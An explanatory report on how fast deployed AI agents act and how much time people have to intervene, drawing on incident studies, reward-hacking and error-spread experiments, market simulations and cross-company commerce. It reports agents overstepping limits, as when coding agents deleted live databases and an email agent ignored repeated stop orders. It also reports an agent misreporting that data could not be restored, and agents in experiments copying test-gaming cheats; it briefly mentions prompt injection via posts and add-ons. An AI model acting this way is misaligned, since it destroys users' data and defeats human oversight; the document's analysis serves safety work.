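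Other delays occur because organisations could lose out by sharing information. FERC and NERC found that Imperial did not know that more than 600 megawatts of Mexican generation was offline for maintenance, though the coordinator and California's grid operator did. Had Imperial known, it could have started other generators or taken other measures to protect its transformers. Electricity traders can profit from knowing about a power station's outage, and Arizona Public Service reported that market concerns had made such information hard to get.

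The coordinator drafted a confidentiality agreement that required companies to keep shared data away from their trading staff. Fewer than 30 of about 100 organisations had signed it when the inquiry was finishing its work, more than seven months after the blackout.

Joint exercises may even hide such conflicts, because nobody loses money or customers in a simulation. A company that readily shuts down its service in a drill may hesitate when the shutdown is real and mainly protects someone else. The organisations need to agree beforehand who will pay, who will be liable and what data they will share, or give a third party the power to decide.

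In an emergency, the two kinds of delay can be hard to separate. A manager who hesitates to cut off customers may doubt that the danger is real or fear being blamed for the cut. Better information would reduce the doubt, but the fear would remain unless the rules protected people who stopped a service in good faith and turned out to be wrong.

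## Recorded failures of deployed AI agents

Nobody has shown that an AI agent caused any of the blackouts, market crashes or large cloud outages that investigators have examined in detail. The failures attributed to agents are mostly smaller, and the evidence about them comes from news stories, social media posts and company statements. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University drew their 695 incidents from such records.

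### Choosing and sorting the incidents

The search covered two public repositories, the AIAAIC repository (2,249 records) and the AI Incident Database (1,505), as both stood on 17 June 2026. Searching for 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot" produced 950 distinct candidates. Each was checked against its news reports, and 255 were rejected because the system was not an agent, it had not caused a real failure, or the failure did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it.

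The search missed an estimated 230 eligible incidents, or a quarter of the total. This figure extrapolates from a sample of 280 of the 2,775 records the search had passed over, in which the researchers found 23 that belonged in the study. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

The study also defines an agent broadly, as an AI system that perceives its surroundings, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards a user's goals. The 695 incidents therefore include chatbots, a voice assistant that played loud music at 2 am, and a fatal crash involving a car's driver-assistance system. The Australian telecommunications bot that kept dispatching technicians dates from 2018, years before companies began to deploy agents built on language models.

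Two of the researchers developed the categories from a random sample of 200 incidents and revised them over more than sixteen rounds. They ended with 12 types of failure, and one incident can belong to several. They also labelled each system's autonomy as low if a person was involved in each contribution the system made (453 incidents), or high if the system took the lead while people only delegated, approved or observed (242 incidents).

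To test reliability, both researchers independently coded the same 139 incidents. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.95 for autonomy and 0.91 for each of the two categories most relevant to response time. These scores are high, but the last two categories are rare. A random sample of 139 incidents would contain about 12 of one and 8 of the other, so a few more disagreements would have noticeably lowered their scores.

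### Too late to stop, or unable to

The category "no timely intervention" covers the 60 incidents that people could see but not stop in time. An incident counts as "intervention or handoff failure" if people tried to stop the system or hand the problem to a person, but the attempt did not restore control.

| Category | High autonomy (242 incidents) | Low autonomy (453 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention | 54 (22%) | 6 (1%) |
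| Intervention or handoff failure | 17 (7%) | 25 (6%) |

The contrast in the first row follows partly from the definitions. A person involved in each contribution can usually stop the next one, so a low-autonomy system will rarely leave people without a chance to intervene. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also more recent, so newer products and changes in what journalists report could explain some of the difference.

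Some of the 54 cases, such as the export of 45,000 customer records, were not a matter of speed. Wang and colleagues do not count the fast ones separately, so the individual cases are more informative.

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, describes what happened:

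1. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential that did not match.
2. It decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also permitted deletions.
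4. It sent one command, which deleted the live data and the backups stored with it. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but Railway's programming interface had already carried out the deletion. Someone who made the same deletion through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. A ten-minute response would then have been soon enough, even with an agent that was just as fast. Railway has since given its programming interface the same 48-hour delay, so people have time to undo deletions made there too.

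Railway keeps separate disaster backups and eventually recovered all the data, but much of the harm came from the slow recovery. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. He had restored a three-month-old backup and was helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records and calendars while their customers arrived to collect cars.

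Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab says tokens with narrower permissions existed but concedes that the easiest way to create one gave it more access than the work required. On either account, the agent could use a permission its task did not need.

Someone watching the agent search unrelated files for a token might have stopped it before it sent the command. Crane gives no times for those earlier steps, so a person may have had longer than nine seconds to intervene.

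### An agent that kept deleting email

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, had time to object when her agent went wrong, but her objections had no effect. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. It had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software summarises earlier parts of a session to save space, and the summary left out her instruction.

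*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) found at least one compaction in 9.7% of about 4,300 coding sessions from 43 developers. An instruction that exists only in the conversation can therefore disappear during ordinary use.

A screenshot on programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026) shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and ordered it to stop at 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept running commands. She ran to the computer hosting it, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying it stopped only when she killed all its processes.

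Yue recognised the problem and decided what to do within about a minute. Nearly all the delay came in the last stage of response, getting the intervention to take effect. A slower agent would have deleted fewer emails before she reached the computer. With a stop button that worked from her phone, she would not have had to run to the computer.

Wang and colleagues report that she irreversibly lost more than 200 emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. One command in the screenshot was meant to move old emails to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so some may have been recoverable.

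### Replit's freeze and Kiro's permissions

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). The freeze was an instruction that the software did not enforce. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and by developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

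The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back. He recovered it himself, and later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer. If people rely on an agent to explain its own failure, a wrong answer can delay them for longer than the failure took.

Amazon's Kiro agent deleted a software environment while fixing a bug. The main dispute is over what caused the 13-hour outage. Wang and colleagues, relying on press reports, write that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must approve changes to live systems.

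Amazon attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a company spokesperson who placed the outage in one of Amazon's two regions in mainland China. Amazon also denies press reports, repeated by Wang and colleagues, of a second such incident.

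In both accounts, access was too broad. They differ on whether the agent's decision was also a cause. It could have been, since an engineer with the same access might have fixed the bug without deleting anything. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in blaming the settings. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which adds human approval but does not slow the agent. Neither account gives the time when the deletion happened or when it was detected.

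### How fast agents act

Measured times show how far language-model agents lag behind the automation in power grids and markets:

| System | Typical time for one action |
|---|---|
| Trading program | Less than 0.001 seconds |
| Protective relay and circuit breaker | About 0.1 seconds |
| Coding agent | About 5 seconds |
| Agent operating a computer through its screen, 2025 | About 90 seconds |

The coding figure comes from Zhu and colleagues. In the median step, the model took 4.9 seconds to generate its output and the resulting command took 0.1 seconds to run. In one step in ten, generation took more than 20 seconds. The last row is an estimate from *OSWorld-Human* (2025), in which one agent needed over 40 minutes for a task and another took almost twice as long, completing it in 54 steps. Newer models may be considerably faster.

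A user who first sees a command when it starts to run cannot even press a button within a tenth of a second. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solves this by asking for approval before each command by default. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

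If each of these agents had been ten times slower, the PocketOS deletion would have taken 90 seconds and still finished before Crane raised the alarm. Lemkin learned of the Replit deletion only afterwards, so a slower agent would probably not have helped him either. Only Yue would clearly have benefited, because she was watching. At any speed, a token limited to web addresses would have protected PocketOS, and an enforced block on changes would have protected Lemkin. In these cases, broad permissions and commands that took effect immediately were more dangerous than the agent's speed.

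A quick human response matters more when one command sets off a long series of deletions. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted a developer's files this way. At a steady rate of about 470 files a second, stopping it after 20 seconds would have limited the loss to about 9,300 files.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million agent actions and judged 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, to be irreversible. If a company required approval only for those, its agents would stop about 8 times in every 1,000 actions. But irreversible actions are hard to recognise beforehand. Railway's software received the PocketOS deletion as an ordinary request with a valid token, and the agent later explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only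 the staging environment.

### What the records leave out

Crane, Yue and Lemkin all publicised their own failures. As with the large disasters, successful interventions attract less attention, and companies may prefer not to disclose their failures either. Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Most of these interruptions were probably routine, since the most common reason was to supply missing information or a correction. But if even a small fraction prevented serious harm, the repositories omit many successful interventions.

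The repositories also rarely record timings. According to Wang and colleagues, neither repository records how many actions an agent took between the last human input and the harm, or whether anyone could have undone the result. The AI Incident Database's entry on OpenClaw gives a date but no times of day. The minute-by-minute timings are known only from a screenshot that Yue posted.

Almost all these cases involve one agent working for one person or company, partly because Wang and colleagues excluded failures that unfolded entirely among agents. They also found no incident in which agents acted for parties with conflicting interests. The collection is therefore little help in judging how failures spread between agents, which researchers have mostly studied through experiments.

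Some of the harm reached outsiders. While exploring a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. An agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote a login check that admitted unauthorized users and blocked authorized ones. Nothing in the process of building and publishing applications caught the flaw, so more than 170 went live with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

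## Experiments on failures spreading between AI agents

Researchers study how failures spread between AI agents by introducing a false statement or a bad habit into a group, or waiting for one to appear, and counting how many agents pick it up. They usually measure time in rounds of work, but whether a person can intervene depends on how many minutes the spread takes.

### Copying a teammate's cheat

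For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and preregistered the design and predictions of each. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

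When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a file of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, where submissions that passed the tests were labelled "accepted". Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Nobody had planted a cheat in these teams, but a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When agents working alone read this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that did not see it.

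Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code cheated too. The rejected code stayed where other agents could read it, and Vaid has not yet tested whether removing it would stop the spread.

The cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%, so replacing an agent may remove most of the effect.

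These percentages come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used in 14 of the 17 experiments. Results from other models varied widely. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. At that rate the share doubles about every two rounds, but four measurements are too few to show exponential growth.

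In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of other agents. Vaid chose only the first cheater's position, so the gap may partly reflect agents that would have cheated anyway. The team experiments in which Vaid planted the cheat and varied its label are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes agents to cheat.

Whether cheating spread depended on the task. On the second problem, no agents cheated in any of 3,055 submissions, even though the networks still contained a planted cheater.

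Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds with warnings and 30% without them. In teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the file already showed it as accepted.

### When honest work dilutes the cheating

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained two small models until they cheated on coding tests. They then showed the resulting code to agents running 14 models without this training. After seeing ten examples from the small model whose cheating spread more, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%.

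Vaid found nearly the reverse, with OpenAI's models copying cheats and a newer Claude model refusing to. The two studies used different model versions and different kinds of cheating, so neither supports a general ranking of companies. Even GPT-5.5 cheated in roughly 15% to 25% of cases after its first attempt failed and it received the error messages.

Hu and colleagues also passed code along chains, where each agent learned from the previous agent's successful submissions. Across all the tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, which an agent could solve honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains. It grew in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, and code comments justifying the cheat became more common and more persuasive.

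Hu and colleagues derive a threshold for this growth:

*R = k × θ / u*

Here *k* is the number of examples each agent sees, *θ* is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of those examples shows cheating, and *u* is its success rate when none do. A small amount of cheating grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Suppose each agent sees five examples and cheats 10% of the time when exactly one of them shows cheating. If agents normally solve 80% of their tasks, *R* is about 0.6 and the cheating dies out. If they solve only 40%, *R* is 1.25 and the cheating spreads.

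Groups of agents could also correct the problem. When one agent combined the work of four others, almost no cheats survived if at least one of the untrained agents had also passed the tests. Separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats, but the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions.

### One false statement in a workflow

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied factual errors instead of cheating. They tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents, planting an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, in some cases within two or three messages. Including a reviewer agent did not reliably prevent this.

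Where an error began strongly affected how far it spread. In two frameworks where a coordinator directs several workers, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

Agents are built to follow their instructions, so an error planted in those instructions was unusually persuasive. When Xie and colleagues inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final output, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so in 47% of runs. Malicious messages disguised as legitimate ones got through far more often.

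An unprotected run took about 41 seconds on average, so an error could reach the whole team and the finished work before a supervisor had read the messages. Later corrections also left more to clean up. On average, there had been one round of contaminated work before a correction at the second step and about four before a correction at the sixth.

Xie and colleagues built a filter that checks each message against established facts and sends back any that contradict them. Depending on how strict the filter was, it kept the final output clean in 89% to 94% of runs, but successful runs took about 150 to 218 seconds. With checking on but blocking off, only 3% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2% with no protection. An alarm would probably be no more effective if nobody could act on it within 41 seconds.

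### Ideas that agents pass on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) tested whether agents would adopt a belief and persuade others of it. The experiments used teams of six agents working for 30 turns, and chains in which the belief had to persist through up to ten handovers. Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones.

The more capable models resisted, with some exceptions. In many chains, agents reworded the message until little of the original belief was left. A short warning in the agents' instructions protected them almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited" and had to refine their messages over many generations to make them spread this well.

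### Herding in simulated markets

Agents can also fail together without persuading each other, because they read the same news or react to the same price. Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated this in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measuring time in seconds instead of rounds.

Wang and Saxena first asked three language models what to do with 300 shares in a company after a fake headline about an investigation into it. One model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading with up to 800 agents that made the same choices at the same rates. Each agent made a decision every 240 seconds, because a popular trading framework took at least that long to reach one.

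With 100 agents following the model DeepSeek, the headline caused a crash of 5% or more in 2% of runs. This rose to 92% of runs with 200 agents and 100% with 300. In one run with 400 agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes while the agents were deciding, then fell to about $91 as their orders arrived. Because the agents were slow, people had a few minutes to act, but they could not tell from the price that anything was wrong.

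The agents had not influenced each other before they started selling. A second test shows their influence on each other more clearly. A large outside sale pushed the price down, and agents reacted to the fall, including the part other agents had caused. Without the agents, the price would have fallen 9.2%. It fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and 35.9% when they decided every 60 seconds. Agents based on a model that ignored price changes added nothing to the fall.

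Wang and Saxena also tested several safeguards:

- **The exchange pause.** The pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The selling was spread over about four minutes, so the recent average price that sets the limit fell too.
- **A freeze on orders.** An automatic freeze after an unusual fall within one minute cut the average headline crash from about 9.6% to 1.1%. With 400 agents, it also halted trading between 0.6 and 2.4 times in a calm hour for the two models that traded without news.
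- **Automatic selling at a loss.** When a rule sold an agent's shares after a 3% loss, each sale triggered others, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.
- **Uneven timing.** When agents decided at different intervals, from 60 to 600 seconds, 400 of them crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of all of them. With 600 agents, it still crashed in 97%.

These results describe a thinly traded stock, and a deeper market would need more agents to crash.

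Other market experiments found less instability. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a classic laboratory market where human traders tend to produce bubbles and crashes. The models did not reliably produce large bubbles, but their strategies varied less than people's. Agents may therefore be more stable than human traders in ordinary conditions but more likely to all make the same mistake.

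A shared bias can also affect ordinary shopping. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with an agent acting for each. Customers' agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. They all had this bias from the start, so no mistake spread between them.

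The bias rewards businesses for replying quickly. A restaurant that has a person check each offer before its agent sends it may lose the order to a competitor that skips the check. Competition could therefore lead businesses to drop human review even if they would all prefer to keep it.

### From rounds to minutes

| Experiment | Extent of the spread | Clock time |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating in networks of 256 agents | 11% to 30% over three rounds | Not reported |
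| Cheating along chains of coding agents | Grew or persisted on some hard tasks | Not reported |
| A false notice in a team's instructions | Every agent in five of six frameworks | About 41 seconds for an unprotected run |
| Beliefs in teams and chains | Varied by belief and model | Not reported |
| A fake headline and 400 trading agents | A price fall of about 9% | About four minutes before the fall began |

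Vaid reports no times for the networks, but each agent could use its tools up to 20 times in a round. If we assume each use took five seconds, a round would last up to 100 seconds and the rise from 11% to 30% would take up to five minutes. A supervisor who needed half an hour to respond would then act long after the rise.

If agents read each other's work once a day, the same three rounds could take three days. The time people have to respond depends on both how fast each agent runs and how often agents exchange work. An organisation can slow the spread without slowing the agents' own tasks by holding new work back from the shared record until someone has checked it.

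### How realistic the experiments are

**Shared models.** The agents in most of these groups ran the same model, so they shared its weaknesses. A company may well use one model for a whole team of agents too. Reid and colleagues warn that such agents can agree on a wrong answer, so having them vote does little to catch errors, and that an AI reviewer can have the same problem. Mixing models helps only in some cases. When Wang and Saxena combined three models, the outside sale pushed the price down 12.8% instead of 17.3%, but the fake headline still caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents.

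Vaid's agents worked on small tasks and could not pass every test honestly, which made cheating unusually attractive. Most real programming tasks have an honest solution, and the chains that Hu and colleagues studied suggest that honest successes would make cheating less common. But a company's shared files may last for months, so a bad example could reach many more agents than it did in the experiment's few rounds.

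In many of the experiments, researchers also planted the first failure, so the results show what happens after a mistake but not how often one occurs in practice. Real cases can be hard to interpret too. In one incident, agents appeared to pick up bad behaviour from a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

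None of these experiments included a person who could pause the agents, so they measure how far a failure spreads when nobody intervenes. The warnings, reviewers and automatic freezes give some idea of what intervening could achieve, but not of how long a person would take to do it.

The experiments had no real commercial counterparties. The coding agents worked towards a common goal and could read each other's files. Agents from separate companies would usually see much less of each other's work, which should make it harder for them to copy habits or pass on warnings. The market simulations gave agents separate owners, but the customers and businesses in Magentic Marketplace were synthetic and could not lose real money, dispute a payment or stop dealing with a company whose agent had behaved badly.

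## Whether AI agents dealing across organisations shorten the window

Companies and shoppers already let AI agents spend money, but the agents usually deal with a person or an ordinary website. An agent that buys shoes from a normal online shop removes only the shopper's pause. When two agents negotiate a price and close the deal, the seller's pause disappears too.

### How much agents buy and sell

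Agents still account for very little of online shopping. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports an estimate, cited by Mastercard in July, that agents handle 0.4% of the world's e-commerce transactions and 0.2% of their value. The average purchase through an agent is therefore about half the size of the average online purchase. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year but did not disclose how many involved agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expects agent transactions to remain "very small" next to the rest of its business over the next four quarters.

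Some faster-growing figures measure use of AI tools rather than payments by agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI tools to US retail sites was 91% higher than a year earlier, but this counts visits, including those of people who followed a chatbot's link and paid for the goods themselves. Dynamic Business' *Retailers using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* cites a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians in which 37% had tried a personal AI agent, but people can try an agent without letting it pay for anything.

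Businesses have gone further than shoppers in some areas, though often with an agent on only one side. Reid and colleagues give several examples from mid-2026:

| Use | What the software does | Who or what is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart's supplier negotiations | Pactum's agents negotiate terms within set limits | People |
| Freight booking | HappyRobot's agents negotiate rates by phone and email | Mostly people |
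| Retail pricing | Revionics' system changes prices many times a day | Competitors' prices, which software may also set |
| Online advertising | Bidding programs compete in auctions that finish in milliseconds | Other programs, not yet based on language models |

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) describes agents that already close deals with suppliers while their owners are still deciding how much authority to give them. Lio, a startup that sells purchasing agents, begins with a person approving every round of a negotiation. Its chief executive told an interviewer that customers then let the agents act alone, first on purchases of a few thousand dollars and eventually on some worth hundreds of thousands (鲍, in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*). He was promoting his product, but the pattern is plausible. If it is typical, pauses for human approval will disappear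 gradually, starting with the smallest purchases.

Deals between AI agents are still new enough to make the news. At a Moscow technology conference in November 2026, the organisers announced Russia's first cross-border deal between a Russian AI agent and an Indian one, according to Осипов (2026), in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined scene, set in "the near future", in which a personal agent questions three car dealers' sales agents.

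However, a company may not know it is dealing with an agent. Reid and colleagues point out that a customer's agent can use the website or phone line meant for people without identifying itself as an agent, so counts of agent-to-agent dealing are probably too low.

### Whether a cascade has happened

Reid and colleagues document no real case in which a failure passed from one company's AI agents to another's and kept spreading. Their examples of such failures in trade are hypothetical.

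The closest real evidence concerns deliberate attacks. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions in posts that other agents would read. The count does not show how many agents obeyed. Attackers have also hidden instructions in add-ons that agents download from online marketplaces, and security researchers have confirmed some incidents. Such an add-on can harm many companies even if their agents never deal with each other.

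In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro, a vice president at the network company Cisco, describes a hypothetical case in which three agents, each doing its job correctly, bring down a database in two minutes. Engineers then need three days to reconstruct what happened. All three agents belong to one company, which could switch them off. The real failures he cites in support, including those at Amazon and Cloudflare in 2025, involved ordinary automation.

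The lack of documented cases is only weak reassurance. Agents have done little business with each other so far, and the companies affected by a small cascade might record it as several unrelated mistakes.

### Three levels of authority

In their framework, Reid and colleagues, who work at Australia's Gradient Institute, sort systems of agents by the rules that all the agents have in common:

| Level | Common rules | Who can stop the whole system |
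|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation sets them for all its agents | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on them, or a platform imposes them | Nobody alone, unless the rules give someone that power |
| Open environment | None that bind everyone, though some participants may adopt voluntary standards | Nobody |

A company that runs all the agents handling its insurance claims can pause them, change their permissions or read their logs. If it sends an agent into an online marketplace, it keeps those powers over that agent only. The marketplace may be able to suspend other sellers' agents, but the company has to ask it to. On the open internet there may be no one to ask, and the company may not know who owns the other agent.

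Dealings across a boundary can be safe. Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which passes between two regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow the same international rules. AI agents still have few shared rules of this kind.

An organisation can also change levels without meaning to. Reid and colleagues say that a company enters an open environment by choosing to operate there, but they warn that a customer-service system built for people becomes a system of several owners' agents as soon as a customer sends an agent to it. The customer then makes the choice for the company, perhaps months after the company tested the system.

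Each company's logs cover only its own activity. Suppose ten insurers sell similar policies and many customers use agents to find the cheapest. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and thousands of agents switch their customers to it at once. It raises its price to slow the rush, so the agents all move to the next insurer, which also raises its price. Each insurer sees only its own customers arrive and leave, and each customer sees one sensible switch. Only someone with data from the whole market could see that the customers are moving together.

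The companies can't always solve this by comparing logs afterwards. They may identify the same agent differently, or disagree about whether someone has altered a record. Even when they use the same form, one company may use "deadline" to mean the day goods leave the warehouse and another may use it to mean the day they arrive.

An action is harder to undo when it involves another organisation. If one department of a company orders 500 chairs from another by mistake, a manager can cancel the order. If the chairs come from a different company, the seller may already have shipped them, turned away another buyer or hired a subcontractor. To cancel, the buyer then needs the seller's consent, a contract that allows cancellation, or a court ruling. Sharing confidential data by mistake is even harder to undo, because the sender cannot ensure that the recipient's copy is deleted.

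The framework is useful for working out who could act, but it includes no measurements of how long they would take.

### A false shortage at four companies

The following example uses invented times to compare the speed of agents with that of their owners. A wholesaler has 5,000 bearings on its shelves, but its stock file lists only 50. Purchasing agents at four companies check stock and delivery dates every five minutes. An agent that finds a shortage needs two more minutes to choose a seller, agree terms and place an order. That allows 24 steps at five seconds each, the typical time per step for coding agents.

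| Company | What its agent does | Order placed by |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | Orders 5,000 bearings from a factory and tells customers to expect a six-week wait | Minute 7 |
| Motor maker | Buys bearings from a more expensive seller and delays its own deliveries | Minute 14 |
| Pump maker | Buys motors from another manufacturer and delays its own deliveries | Minute 21 |
| Building firm | Buys pumps from another manufacturer | Minute 28 |

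Every agent has responded sensibly to what it read. Three of the four companies have no error in their own records.

A buyer at the building firm notices the unusual order at minute 30. The people then need much longer than the agents did:

| What people do | Time needed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Read the building firm's log | 15 minutes | Minute 45 |
| Phone the pump maker, the motor maker and the wholesaler in turn | 20 minutes each | Minute 105 |
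| Check the wholesaler's shelves | 15 minutes | Minute 120 |
| Agree which orders to cancel and who pays | 60 minutes | Minute 180 |

The agents place all four orders in 28 minutes, and the people then need two and a half hours to agree on what to do about them. If human buyers had checked the same listings once a day, the orders would have taken about four working days, leaving plenty of time for phone calls.

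But the intervention window can stay open after an agent places an order. The four companies can still cancel everything that afternoon at little cost if the sellers don't start work until the next morning. If the sellers ship within an hour, it is too late to cancel most of the orders. With digital goods, data or instant payments, the harm may happen at the same moment as the order.

One person could also stop this failure. Suppose a warehouse worker at the wholesaler sees the first order at minute 8, knows the shelves are full, and corrects the delivery notice by minute 11. The motor maker's agent next checks at minute 12 and finds nothing wrong, so the other three companies never order anything. The hours of phone calls are necessary only after the mistake has spread across several companies.

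### Why the window may shrink

Replacing the human buyers in the example with agents shortens the time available and also removes four people who could each have doubted the shortage. The motor maker's buyer might have phoned the wholesaler to complain about the six-week wait and uncovered the mistake by accident. An agent could make the same enquiry, but another agent might answer it from the same wrong stock file.

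Agents at different companies may also make the same mistake independently. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues, which compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, random errors would match only a third of the time. Companies cannot easily protect themselves by choosing models that their trading partners don't use, because they usually don't know which models those partners use.

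Shopping agents may be even less varied. Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026) reports that Meta's agent Muse placed 53% of orders from AI agents, according to the fraud-prevention company Forter. Forter can count only the orders it sees, so the share across all shops could be quite different. But if one product does make half of these purchases, a single faulty update could send many customers to the wrong seller on the same day. *SoK* describes a similar risk in power, water and other essential services, where organisations that seem independent may rely on the same model, data or cloud provider.

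The shared model matters less in the bearing example, because four different models could all have reacted to the false shortage by buying elsewhere, which was a reasonable response.

The strongest part of the case is that the whole system is hard to stop. The building firm can turn off its own purchasing agent at minute 30, but this does not affect the other three orders. The blackouts of 2006 and 2011 showed that people in several organisations can lose most of their time working out whose problem it is. Agents that keep working in the meantime can finish before those people agree, even if the agents are not especially fast.

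### Why it may not

In the example, how often the agents check for news matters more than how fast they work. If they worked ten times more slowly, each order would take 20 minutes instead of two, and the fourth would come at minute 100, still well before the companies agreed. If they worked at normal speed but checked once an hour, the fourth order would come at minute 248. A company can have its agent check less often without making it any worse at negotiating.

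Some agents also do work that people weren't doing, so they don't remove a human pause. Lio's chief executive said that large companies rarely negotiated purchases under $50,000, because they didn't have enough staff. An agent that negotiates these purchases adds a step, though somebody may already have been approving them.

**Spending limits** take little effort to set up, but a limit usually applies to one company's agent or one order, so a cascade of many small orders can get past it. If each of the four agents in the example may spend $10,000 and each places a $9,000 order, all four orders go through, for a total of $36,000. Limits also protect less if companies keep raising them, as Lio's customers did.

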